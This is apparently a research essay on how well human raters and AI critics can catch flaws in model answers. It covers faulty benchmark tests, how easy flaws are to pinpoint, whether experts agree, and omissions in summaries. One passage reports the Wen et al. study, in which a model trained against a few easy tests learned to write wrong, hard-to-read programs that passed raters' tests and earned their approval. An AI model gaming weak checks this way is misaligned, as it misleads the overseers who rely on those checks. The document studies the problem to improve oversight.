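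SWE-bench Verified also shows how hard it is to write correct tests, even with a lot of expert help. Each of its problems comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. A model gets the issue's description and the project's files but not the tests, and it succeeds only if its change passes every test. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original benchmark contained faulty problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

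OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

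One problem required a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but the description did not mention that name. A programmer could solve the problem in full, call the function something else and fail before the tests checked what the program did. Another problem came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that had fixed three separate issues. The tests checked all three although the description covered only one, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

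The 59.4% applies to problems that were difficult for o3, and these were more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. That is about 82 problems. Even if the 362 problems outside this group were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

A model can pass a test of this kind if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. The expected result came from the project's history, so a model that didn't know that history could fail with good code.

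OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers identified 200 of the 731 tasks as faulty, while software engineers identified 249. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

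These were well-resourced attempts to write tests for professional use, so a test that a critic writes in a few seconds deserves at least as much suspicion. Before accepting a failing test as proof of a bug, a rater should find the part of the user's request that supports the expected result, which can take much longer than running the test.

### Raters who could run the code and were still misled

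Experiments by Wen and colleagues show that running a program can help little without good inputs. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program to judge whether it solved a difficult algorithmic problem. They could write and run their own tests. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, 35 raters had three minutes to judge an AI's answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Neither group had help from a critic.

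The table compares their verdicts on answers from models before and after training. In the two reading experiments, the rewards came from models trained on human judgments of either similar arguments or general chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
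| Reading, judgments of general answers | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Raters approved fewer wrong answers on programming tasks than on reading tasks, but this does not show how much being able to run the code helped, because the programming raters also had more time, different backgrounds and different material.

Training had taught the programming model to pass weak tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they first studied how raters checked the code. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available for a problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

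After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. One program passed all four of its rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it failed nearly three-quarters of the full set of tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also more complicated and harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

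The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its 7-billion-parameter models were far weaker than current ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the reading experiments, including stories cut too short to answer the questions, so those results are poor evidence about what normal RLHF does. The raters did approve more wrong answers, but the faulty setup may explain why the model's wrong answers were so misleading. Truncated stories could not have affected the programming experiment, but its reward only imitated human approval, so it is best read as evidence of what happens when a model trains against a few easy tests.

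Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which for programs meant passing the full set of tests. The models became more accurate, and the rate at which raters approved wrong answers rose much less. The programming raters also became better at knowing when to be confident. Better tests during training reduced the problem for code, but essays and policy memos rarely have anything comparable.

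A critic could have helped these raters by suggesting the unusual inputs they failed to try. Wen and colleagues did not test this, and in CriticGPT's contest-programming experiment, raters had critiques but could not run the code.

### What to look for in a sample of critiques

Anyone considering a critic for a task can learn a good deal from about 30 of its critiques of typical answers. The first step is to split each critique into separate claims and count how many come with a check. For code, a check is an exact input and an expected result, while for prose it might be a calculation the rater can repeat or a source passage that contradicts the answer. CriticGPT's warning about similarly named directories would not quite count, because the rater still has to invent a path.

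Someone should then time each check, including setting up a program or finding a source. Suppose a critique contains six claims, two that take a minute each to check and four that take five minutes each. A rater with ten minutes per answer can't do all 22 minutes of checking and will have to take some claims on trust.

The last thing to record is where the expected result came from, which might be the user's request, a published standard or the rater's own knowledge. If it came only from the critic, a failing run shows that the program's output differs from what the critic expected, and the rater still has to work out which is right.

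## Can the flaw be pinned to a line?

A failing input proves that a program has a bug, but the rater may still have to find the bug in the code. A critic that quotes the faulty line saves the rater that search. Quotation also helps with an essay, which the rater can't run. A flaw is localizable if someone can show it by pointing to a small part of the answer. Many bugs are localizable, but missing code has no line to quote, and some bugs make sense only when the reader compares two distant parts of a program.

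### What a location does for the rater

When a critic quotes the lines it objects to, the rater can look for the flaw there instead of searching the whole answer. The rater can also judge each complaint separately. In CriticGPT's critique of the file-path function, the comments on the security check and on the printed errors belong to different lines, so a rater can accept one and reject the other. If the critic had written only that the function "handles paths and errors insecurely", the rater would have had to separate the complaints before judging either.

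Locations also make raters' findings easier to compare. If two raters mark the line that checks how the path starts, they probably mean the same bug, even if they describe it differently. If both write only "insecure", one may be thinking of symbolic links and the other of the error messages.

CriticGPT ties each comment to a specific passage by quoting it first. Because the comments are separate, a rater can delete one without changing the rest. McAleese and colleagues report that raters kept or deleted comments more often than they reworded them or added their own. The study didn't test a version without quotations, so we can't tell how much the quotations helped. The reason raters added so little is also unclear. CriticGPT may have left them little to add, or they may have stopped looking for flaws once the form was filled in.

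A comment tied to one quotation can still make several points that need separate judgments. CriticGPT's comment on the security check combined two true warnings with a repair that only partly works. A rater who can only keep or delete the whole comment can't reject the repair and keep the warnings.

Giving a flaw's location can save a rater time. Suppose a rater reads code at ten lines a minute and needs two minutes to read a quoted line in context and judge the claim about it. If the claim gives no location, the rater has to reread the whole program, which takes 20 minutes for 200 lines.

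| What the rater checks | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Five located claims | 10 |
| One unlocated claim that is true | About 10 on average |
| One unlocated claim that is false | 20 |
| Five unlocated false claims, with a separate reading for each | 100 |

When a critic doesn't say where a flaw is, a true claim takes less time to check than a false one. The rater can stop on reaching the flaw, which will be halfway through on average if it is equally likely to be anywhere. If the claim is false, the rater has to read to the end, and a rater in a hurry will be tempted to accept or reject it without checking.

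### Symptom, cause and repair

It isn't always obvious which line a critic should quote. A failure can appear in one place and originate in another, and the fix may belong in a third.

Sometimes all of these are close together. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small calculator that returns 5 for 2 − 3. One line adds where it should subtract, and changing that line repairs the program.

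The encryption code that CriticGPT reviewed is a less straightforward case because the symptom and the cause are in different functions. The decryption function accepts altered messages because a line in the encryption function discards the tag meant to reveal tampering. CriticGPT commented on that line, and quoting it is enough to show the flaw. To repair the code, a programmer has to change four lines across the two functions to keep the tag, return it with the encrypted message, read it in the decryption function and check it there.

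*RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Users could choose how many digits a table should show, but Astropy ignored their choice when it exported the table as a web page. An older repair system, Agentless, picked out two functions whose names and purposes matched the complaint. The cause was in a third function, which skipped two set-up steps, and the repair added them. A critic that looks for the code most similar to the symptom can easily quote the wrong function.

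Exact line numbers can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports a case from Django, a Python framework for building websites, in which a model blamed seven specific lines in one file. The actual fix was in a different file and addressed a different cause.

A critic should therefore explain why the quoted line is wrong. Smytzek and colleagues tested such explanations with repair agents, models that search a project, edit its code and run tests. The researchers compared passing and failing test runs and gave the agents an ordered list of the conditions and values that set the failing runs apart. With this list, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 70.9% of bugs, up from 48.5%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers listed only code locations.

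Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave agents correct information from each bug's known repair. The table shows the share of bugs the agents fixed.

| Information given | SWE-bench Verified | Bugs from SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 73.4% | 50.2% |
| Report and location | 76.2% | 53.8% |
| Report and cause | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Report, location and cause | 80.0% | 52.9% |

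The location here is the function or class to change. On SWE-bench Verified, giving the cause helped more than giving the location, and giving both helped most. On SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs need larger repairs, neither made much difference. Fixing a bug is a different job from judging a claim about one, so these figures don't show how much a rater would gain. They do suggest that a critic should explain what is wrong with a line as well as quote it.

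Wrong locations also influenced the agents. When every suggested file was wrong, Shi and colleagues found that agents started with one of those files in 34.5–100% of cases, depending on the model and the method that supplied the suggestions. After starting there, agents later reached a file that needed changing 34.8–95.9% of the time. Agents can easily keep searching, but a rater who finds nothing wrong with the quoted line may reject the claim, even when the bug is real and the critic quoted the wrong place.

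### Bugs that need more than one quotation

Some lines look correct until the reader sees another part of the program. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) discusses a proposed change to Django that should display a year as two digits. The change calls a function named "format" to write the year 476 as "0476", then takes the last two characters. The program crashes because the same file defines its own "format" function, which expects a date. A model assumed the call went to Python's built-in "format", which would have handled the year correctly, and so judged the change equivalent to one that worked.

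A critic that quotes only the call shows the rater a line that looks fine, so even a competent rater could reject a true claim. The critic also needs to quote the definition.

Design faults can also involve two places in the code, with nothing wrong in either. Meta's code reviewer gives a file, a line, a function and a reason for each issue. In an example from Wong and colleagues, it reported that two files contained the same logic for fetching ranking settings and attached the comment to line 267 of one of them. Both copies work. The fault is that a programmer who later changes one may forget the other. The line number alone would not help an engineer, but the reason mentions both files, so the engineer can compare them.

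Other bugs can't be shown convincingly by pointing to a few lines. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, classified errors in programs by seven models. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, 69.1% of the errors of understanding and logic went into a leftover category, which included programs based on a misunderstanding of the whole problem and programs whose overall logic was wrong. If a program solves the wrong problem, every line may do what it was meant to do, so pointing to any one of them explains little. A long argument is similarly hard to criticize when nobody can find the faulty step.

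The CriticGPT results say little about such cases, because McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines.

How often repairs change several files depends heavily on which bugs a benchmark includes. Sepidband and colleagues found that 429 of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified change a single file. For the 221 bugs that Shi and colleagues took from SWE-bench Pro, the average repair changes 3.85 files, and 82.8% change more than one. These figures overstate how many flaws are hard to point to, because a repair can change many places when the flaw shows in only one, as with the discarded tag.

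*Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) reports that models' success at repairing bugs fell sharply as the necessary edits were spread across separate functions, files or packages. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), coding agents could identify the right files and still fail to produce a working repair. A critic may likewise find the right place without understanding the bug well enough to explain it.

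### Missing code

Dou and colleagues give a simple example of a missing check. A function that rotates a list divides by the list's length and keeps the remainder, so it crashes when the list is empty. A critic can quote the division, where the crash occurs, but the flaw is that no earlier line checks for an empty list.

Missing code doesn't always cause a crash. Suppose a user asks for a function that deletes a customer's records and their backups. Every line of the function works, but it deletes only the records. The critic could quote "and their backups" from the request, which would show the rater what is missing more clearly than any line of the program. Raters of prose can likewise show an omission by pointing to a source.

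CriticGPT has to quote part of the answer before each comment, so it attaches complaints about missing code to nearby code. When it objected that an encryption function had no error handling, it commented on the line that might fail. This works if the missing code clearly belongs in one place, but a missing backup step could go in several.

Missing code accounts for a large share of real bugs. The best-known field data come from *Emulation of Software Faults* (Duraes and Madeira, 2006). A later summary by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, gives the figures for 668 faults in 12 open-source programs. The researchers read developers' post-release corrections and classified each fault by what the correction changed.

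| Type of fault | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something was missing | 429 | 64.2% |
| Something was wrong | 221 | 33.1% |
| Something was unnecessary | 18 | 2.7% |

The missing items included 113 checks or parts of checks and 222 parts of an algorithm, such as a call to another function. A critic can still quote a line for some of the 64% of faults in the sample that involve missing code, because half of a condition can be missing from a line that exists. The sample contains only faults that got past testing before release, and more than a third came from one program, the text editor Vim, so the share may be different for bugs in general.

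Shi and colleagues measured this more directly with newer data. They found that 20.0% of the reference repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and 28.8% of those in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, only add lines and leave every existing line unchanged. In 52.4% of the SWE-bench Verified repairs and 63.6% of the Defects4J repairs, at least one of the places changed only gains new lines.

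Code written by models had the same weakness in 2024. Dou and colleagues found that missing checks for unusual inputs made up 54.4% of the understanding and logic errors on one set of short problems and 30.1% on another. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, so these shares may no longer hold.

### How well models find the right place

Current models are very good at finding a single wrong line in a short program. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming exercises. The solutions had a median length of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty. Three models read each program and a description of what it should do, but could not run any code. They named the right line in 98.2–99.9% of cases. The researchers then disguised the programs by renaming variables, restructuring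 loops and adding useless code, and accuracy was still 96.7–99.9%. In an earlier study cited in the paper, similar disguises made models miss 78% of the faults they had previously found.

These conditions are close to ideal. The models were told that each program contained exactly one bug, whereas a critic has to decide whether there is a bug at all. None of the bugs consisted of missing code or involved two distant lines, and the programs were far shorter than a real project.

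The next table compares this result with tests on whole projects. The tests used different models and measured different things, so the rows show only roughly how results change with the task.

| Task | Source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Name the faulty line in a short, disguised program | Daxerer and colleagues | 96.7–99.9% |
| Open a file that needs changing | Shi and colleagues | 88.6–99.4% |
| Rank a correct file first, SWE-bench Verified | Sepidband and colleagues | 85% |
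| Name exactly the right functions and classes, SWE-bench Verified | Sepidband and colleagues | 69% |
| Name exactly the right functions and classes, Java projects | Sepidband and colleagues | 46% |

Opening the right file is the easiest of these tasks, because the agents typically opened two to five files before editing. Sepidband and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may well do better on the last three rows. All the tests on whole projects began with a bug report or a failing test, which a critic reviewing a new answer doesn't have.

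A method can be good at finding the relevant files but very poor at finding the relevant lines. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests methods that select parts of a project for an agent to read. The best method for finding files included about 71% of the relevant ones in its top 20, but its overlap with the relevant lines was 0.017, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The overlap is low partly because these methods return large blocks of code, but a rater given such a block would still have to do most of the searching.

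A bug may also have more than one correct location. Shi and colleagues compared successful repairs of the same bug and found that they changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J. A test that accepts only the lines in one reference repair will mark some good locations as wrong.

### Measuring this in another domain

Before testing a critic on medical explanations or policy memos, an evaluator can measure how localizable the flaws are. This takes two experts and about 40 flaws that people have already found in real answers. Using planted flaws would overstate localizability, because whoever planted them had to change the answer at a particular place.

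Each expert gets the answer and a description of the flaw. Working alone, the expert marks the smallest passage that would let a competent reader see the flaw, using two passages if one isn't enough. The expert can also record that no passage shows it. For each flaw that both experts mark, the overlap is:

Overlap = sentences marked by both ÷ sentences marked by either

If one expert marks sentences 4 to 6 and the other marks sentences 6 and 7, they share one of the four sentences marked, an overlap of 0.25. The overlap is worth calculating for paragraphs too. *ContextBench* (2026) similarly compares the code an agent read with passages that people had verified, by file, block and line. If the experts agree on the paragraph but not the sentence, a critic that quotes whole paragraphs may be good enough, as long as the paragraphs are short.

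Suppose the experts mark overlapping passages for 24 of the 40 flaws and entirely different passages for 6. Only one expert can mark another 4, and neither can mark the remaining 6, which are 15% of the total. A critic that has to quote something will either miss these unmarked flaws or attach them to a passage that doesn't show the problem. The experts need to discuss the 6 flaws for which they marked different passages. One may have marked the false conclusion and the other the bad assumption behind it, in which case a critic should quote both.

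A third person can then check whether the marked passages are enough by reading only a passage and a one-sentence claim about it, and trying to decide whether the claim is true. Some of the claims need to be false, or someone who accepted them all would get a perfect score. Where the person can't decide, the critic will have to supply more than a quotation from the answer, such as a second passage or an outside source.

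## Do experts agree that it is a flaw?

Two experts can mark the same sentence and still disagree about whether it is flawed. One reader of a policy memo may object that it gives no cost estimate, while another may think a two-page memo doesn't need one.

Disagreements like this leave an evaluator with no single right answer for scoring a critic's recall and precision. They also affect training. If two raters would often prefer different critiques, much of what a reward model learns depends on which rater got each task.

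### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high when most items are fine, even if the raters rarely agree on which items are flawed. Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers as fine or flawed, and the flaws that only one of them reports are split evenly between them.

| | Most answers fine | Answers evenly split |
|---|---|---|
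| Both say fine | 78 | 40 |
| Both say flawed | 2 | 40 |
| Only one says flawed | 20 | 20 |
| **Raw agreement** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 79% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.05** | **0.60** |

In the first set, each rater calls 88 answers fine and 12 flawed. If they handed out those labels at random, both would say "fine" 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would say "flawed" 1.4% of the time, so they would agree on about 79% of answers without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

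κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 22 answers in the first set that at least one rater called flawed, the raters agreed on only 2, so an evaluator would have almost no agreed flaws for testing a critic.

Kappa is unstable when flaws are rare. If two raters judge 100 answers, agree that 97 are fine and one is flawed, and disagree on the other two, kappa is 0.49. If they instead agree that 96 are fine and two are flawed, and still disagree on two, kappa is 0.66. It is safer to report the counts along with either measure.

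### What CriticGPT's raters agreed on

McAleese and colleagues measured raters' agreement separately for each question. Raters agreed much more on whether a critique identified the known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or missed a severe problem. When they compared two critiques of low-scoring code from ordinary ChatGPT data, they often disagreed about which was better. Agreement on that choice was significantly higher when the code contained a planted bug and raters could read a description of it.

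The calculation probably overstates the disagreement somewhat. The researchers checked whether two raters who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one, and broke ties at random. When both raters think the critiques are equally good, they agree, but random tie-breaking counts them as agreeing only half the time.

Raters unsurprisingly agreed most on the question about the known bug. A rater reads that a path check accepts similarly named directories, then looks for that point in the critique, without having to decide how serious the bug is or whether the rest of the code is any good. Raters would probably also agree on the same kind of question about an essay, such as whether a critique mentions that the writer confused two dates. The high agreement comes at least partly from the question, so it is weak evidence that programmers share a standard for code.

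Raters may have agreed more on planted bugs because they had a written description. But the planted bugs were also more severe on average than bugs in ordinary answers, and people may find it easier to agree about severe bugs. Showing raters the same critiques with and without the description would separate the two effects.

Someone other than the author also needs to check a written description. During training, the raters who planted bugs compared three of the models' critiques with one based on their own description. These raters typically scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

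### Training a critic without planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement also explains why critics trained only on unmodified code did so badly, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4 scored these critics by imitating the human evaluation, and the researchers did not follow up with human raters. Another possible cause is that many unmodified answers contain no severe flaw, so raters must often have been comparing two lists of minor complaints. A critic learns little about finding serious bugs from such comparisons, even if everyone agrees on the better list.

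A developer could test the explanation by training a critic on natural errors that an expert has already described. If that critic did as well as one trained on planted bugs, the benefit would come from the written descriptions, and nobody would need to plant errors. That would help with prose, where experts may find it easier to describe a weak argument than to write one that looks convincing.

### Disputes over what counts as a bug

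Programmers don't always agree on what to call a bug. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read 7,401 issue reports that the developers of five open-source Java projects had marked as fixed. Under the researchers' rules, 33.8% of the reports labeled as bugs were something else: 9.0% asked for improvements to existing features, 5.1% concerned documentation, 3.9% requested new features, 2.8% concerned reorganizing code, and 13.0% fell into a leftover category.

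Careless labeling probably explains much of this. Herzig and colleagues point out that the person who files a report chooses its label, that many tracking systems select "bug" by default, and that developers rarely correct the label after fixing the problem.

Other cases are real disputes. Someone reported that the content-storage system Jackrabbit could use too much memory when it fetched data from an Oracle database, so the developers wrote an algorithm that used less. The researchers counted this as an improvement because the program contained no defect. A user whose server had run out of memory would probably have called it a bug. Under the researchers' rules, a change that brings a feature into line with its documentation is also an improvement, though many programmers would call it a bug fix. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would have produced different figures.

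The researchers' own disagreements are a better guide to how often experts differ. One researcher classified all the reports, and a second reclassified the 3,093 that the first considered mislabeled, without seeing the new labels. They differed on 340 of them, or 11%. (The paper reports that 94% matched, but its counts give 89%.) Both used the same written rules, and the second presumably knew that the first doubted the original labels. Two programmers without shared rules or that knowledge would probably disagree more often.

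Yet the developers had acted on every one of these reports. People can agree that something needs fixing while disagreeing about whether it is a bug, so raters may find "Should the author change this?" easier to answer than "Is this a flaw?" Raters may also disagree about where to fix it, since Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs of the same bug often change different lines.

### Grading by whether a maintainer would merge the code

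Some newer benchmarks rely openly on the judgment of the people who run a project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what a solution needed before they would merge it. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, affect only the scores of solutions that pass every blocker.

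In one task, a model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the right message, but if a programmer later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had classed this as a blocker, so the solution failed. Another programmer could reasonably call it a nitpick, and running the program wouldn't settle the disagreement.

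Lu and colleagues call the design of these requirements "inherently subjective". To check that the requirements separate good work from bad, each task's author writes four solutions meant to score anywhere from 0 to 100%. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good one. Cognition's researchers then review every task.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a version with stricter requirements and larger tasks. All six models with published scores on both versions did worse on the new one, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropped from third place to last. Because the tasks also changed, these scores don't show how much the stricter requirements contributed to the declines.

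Neither announcement reports how often two maintainers of the same project would make the same decision. The benchmark lets a maintainer set the standard, so it has a usable right answer even if experts in general disagree. Organizations can do the same with prose. The official who receives a department's policy memos could list what would make a memo unusable, and an evaluator could test a critic against that list. The result would apply to that office and might not hold in another.

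### Agreement about critiques and writing

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement rates for critiques of other kinds of answer. Three doctoral students in computing compared critiques of 200 answers, 40 each from dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code, and could call a tie. They then compared the answers a model had revised by following those critiques.

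| What the students compared | Raw agreement between pairs of students | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 58.5–63% | 0.37 |
| Revised answers | 73.5–79.5% | 0.63 |

The kappas are estimates based on the overall shares of wins, ties and losses, and each student's shares may have differed. Yu and colleagues don't report separate rates for each type of task, so we can't tell from their figures whether people agree less about critiques of prose than of code. The figures do show that low agreement is not limited to the raters who worked on CriticGPT.

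The students agreed more about revised answers than about critiques, so it may be better to judge a critique by the revisions it leads to. Yu and colleagues trained their critics this way. A model writes five revisions based on a critique, and a judge model compares each with the original answer twice, once in each order. The critique's score is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, counting a tie as half a win. Seven wins, one tie and two losses give a score of 0.75.

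However, a good revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. When models revised their own answers without a separate critic, the revisions scored 72.6 out of 100 against the originals, with GPT-4 as the judge. The best trained critic raised this only to 84.3. Critic-assisted evaluation also aims to help a rater judge the original answer, and a critique can help a model revise that answer without helping the rater.

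Evaluators can agree on a verdict but disagree about the flaw. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose the better of two answers and write a critique explaining the choice. When a model chose correctly, the study used GPT-5.5 to compare its critique with one by a person. For the 12-billion-parameter model, 17.1% of these critiques had too little in common with the person's main arguments to count as reliable, compared with 25.8% for a version whose training didn't reward the quality of its critiques. Two people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, as when one rater rejects an essay for an unsupported claim and another rejects it for its tone.

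In the same study, the model matched people's preferences 77.7% of the time on a general benchmark, but only 69.6% and 65.2% of the time on two writing benchmarks, where guessing would be right half the time. People may disagree more about writing, or the model may be worse at judging it. To tell which, we would need to know how often people agree with each other.

### Why raters disagree and what to do about it

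The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Some raters are careless, or just tired. A rater who gives the same answer a different verdict a week later probably wasn't reading closely on one of the two occasions. More time helps, and so do more raters. Suppose that a question has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability *q*. Then:

Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

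If two raters agree 60% of the time, each is right about 72% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 81% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, the figures are 89% and 96%. Spot checks can also catch careless work. McAleese and colleagues had raters explain their scores and had a more experienced reviewer check a random sample, typically about 14% of each rater's tasks.

More raters won't help if most of them don't know the subject. In one case from Yu and colleagues, a user wanted a recipe for koldskål, a Danish buttermilk dessert. A critique described it as a cold soup with pickled vegetables, and the revised recipe included pickled cabbage and carrots. Three raters who had never heard of the dish might all accept that critique, but a Danish cook would be right to overrule them. An evaluator should send such claims to a specialist or require a source instead of taking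 a vote.

Two raters who know the subject and read carefully can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. In a memo about speed limits, one may want to open with the number of lives saved, and the other with the effect on journey times. A vote among more raters would only show which view is more common. Someone has to decide what the memo is for and put that in the instructions. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the critic's results separately under each standard.

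Tufano observes that in code review, too, several different comments on the same change can be equally valid. Code reviewers often ask questions, and a critic reviewing a memo could do the same instead of objecting. It could ask, for example, whether the memo's readers already know the costs. The rater can then answer from the instructions, without having to accept or reject a claim that the memo is flawed.

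An evaluator can find out which causes of disagreement matter most by working through a sample of disputed claims. Suppose two raters disagree about 40 claims. Each judges them again without seeing the other's verdicts, and 10 of the disagreements disappear, which suggests carelessness. The raters then exchange written reasons, and 14 more disappear because one of them had missed something. A specialist settles another 6. The last 10 probably reflect different standards, and whoever commissioned the evaluation must choose between them. The raters should write down their reasons before the exchange, so that it is clear when one of them is just giving in.

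### Can a critic help raters agree?

If raters disagree because one of them missed something, a critic may help by pointing it out to both. Low agreement among unaided raters is therefore not enough to rule out using a critic.

In the earlier model of assisted detection, how much a critic raises agreement depends on how easy its claims are to check. Suppose an answer has one real flaw, which each rater has a 30% chance of finding alone. They agree if both find it or both miss it, which happens 58% of the time. If both raters then see a critic that names the flaw 70% of the time, each has a 93% chance of catching the flaw when the critic names it and claims are easy to check, or a 72% chance if claims are hard to check. Overall agreement rises to 78% with easy checking but only to 59% with hard checking. Yet even with hard checking, each rater's overall chance of catching the flaw almost doubles,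 from 30% to 59%, an improvement that the agreement rate barely reflects.

The best evidence that critics show raters problems they had missed comes from a test of mostly non-code tasks. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the score substantially. Without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

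The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and these may have been worse to begin with. Some raters may also have believed the critic's false claims. And the result is more disagreement with the first rater, who never saw a critique. To learn whether critics help raters agree with each other, researchers would need to give two raters the same critique and compare their verdicts with those of two unaided raters.

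Higher agreement could still be a bad sign, because two raters who believe the same false claim agree perfectly. The evaluator should include some critiques with claims already known to be false. If raters accept these claims as readily as true ones, they are deferring to the critic.

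## Omissions in prose

A rater who doubts a critic's claim about a sentence can reread the sentence. When the claim is that something is missing, there is no sentence to reread. In an invented example, researchers give a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200, and their report contains these results:

| Result | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions (main outcome) | 30 | 31 |
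| Average days of symptoms (secondary outcome) | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Withdrawals because of side effects | 14 | 3 |

A model summarizes the report for a health official: "Patients on the drug recovered about a day sooner. Hospital admissions were also recorded. The drug should therefore be offered to everyone at risk."

The summary doesn't mention that side effects led 7% of patients on the drug to drop out, compared with 1.5% on placebo. That is about one extra withdrawal for every 18 patients. If the drug made no difference to withdrawals, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. An official deciding whether to offer the drug to everyone at risk would want to know this. The recommendation and the remark about hospital admissions are also open to criticism, but the rater can see those faults in the text.

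No sentence in the summary is false, and a rater who reads only the summary can't tell that a result is missing. A critic that has to quote the answer before each comment, as CriticGPT does, could quote the recommendation, but rereading it won't show the rater what is wrong. A better critique quotes the report's figures: "The summary omits withdrawals for side effects, which were 14 of 200 on the drug and 3 of 200 on placebo." The rater can find that row in the report in seconds, but then has to read the whole summary to confirm that the result isn't there.

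A critic's claim that a summary omits something can be false because the summary includes it or because the source does not. If the critic says the summary ignores recovery time, the rater can reject the claim by pointing to the summary's first sentence, which mentions it. If the critic says the summary omits two deaths among patients on the drug, the rater has to search the whole report to establish that it mentions no deaths. If the critic had to quote the source for every omission, it would have to invent a quotation to make the second complaint, and the rater could check that quotation against the report.

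To find omissions, a critic has to go through the report, which may run to 30 pages, and ask whether the summary needs each result, whereas to find false statements it checks each sentence of the summary against the report. Most of the report doesn't belong in a three-sentence summary, so a critic could easily list a dozen real but trivial omissions, such as the trial's start date, and make the one that matters hard to find.

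### A critic that helped people find missing content

The main evidence that critics can help with omissions comes from an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI trained a critic to find flaws in summaries that each covered one topic within a passage, such as the setting of a short story. In one example, a narrator describes life under a quiet king, who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

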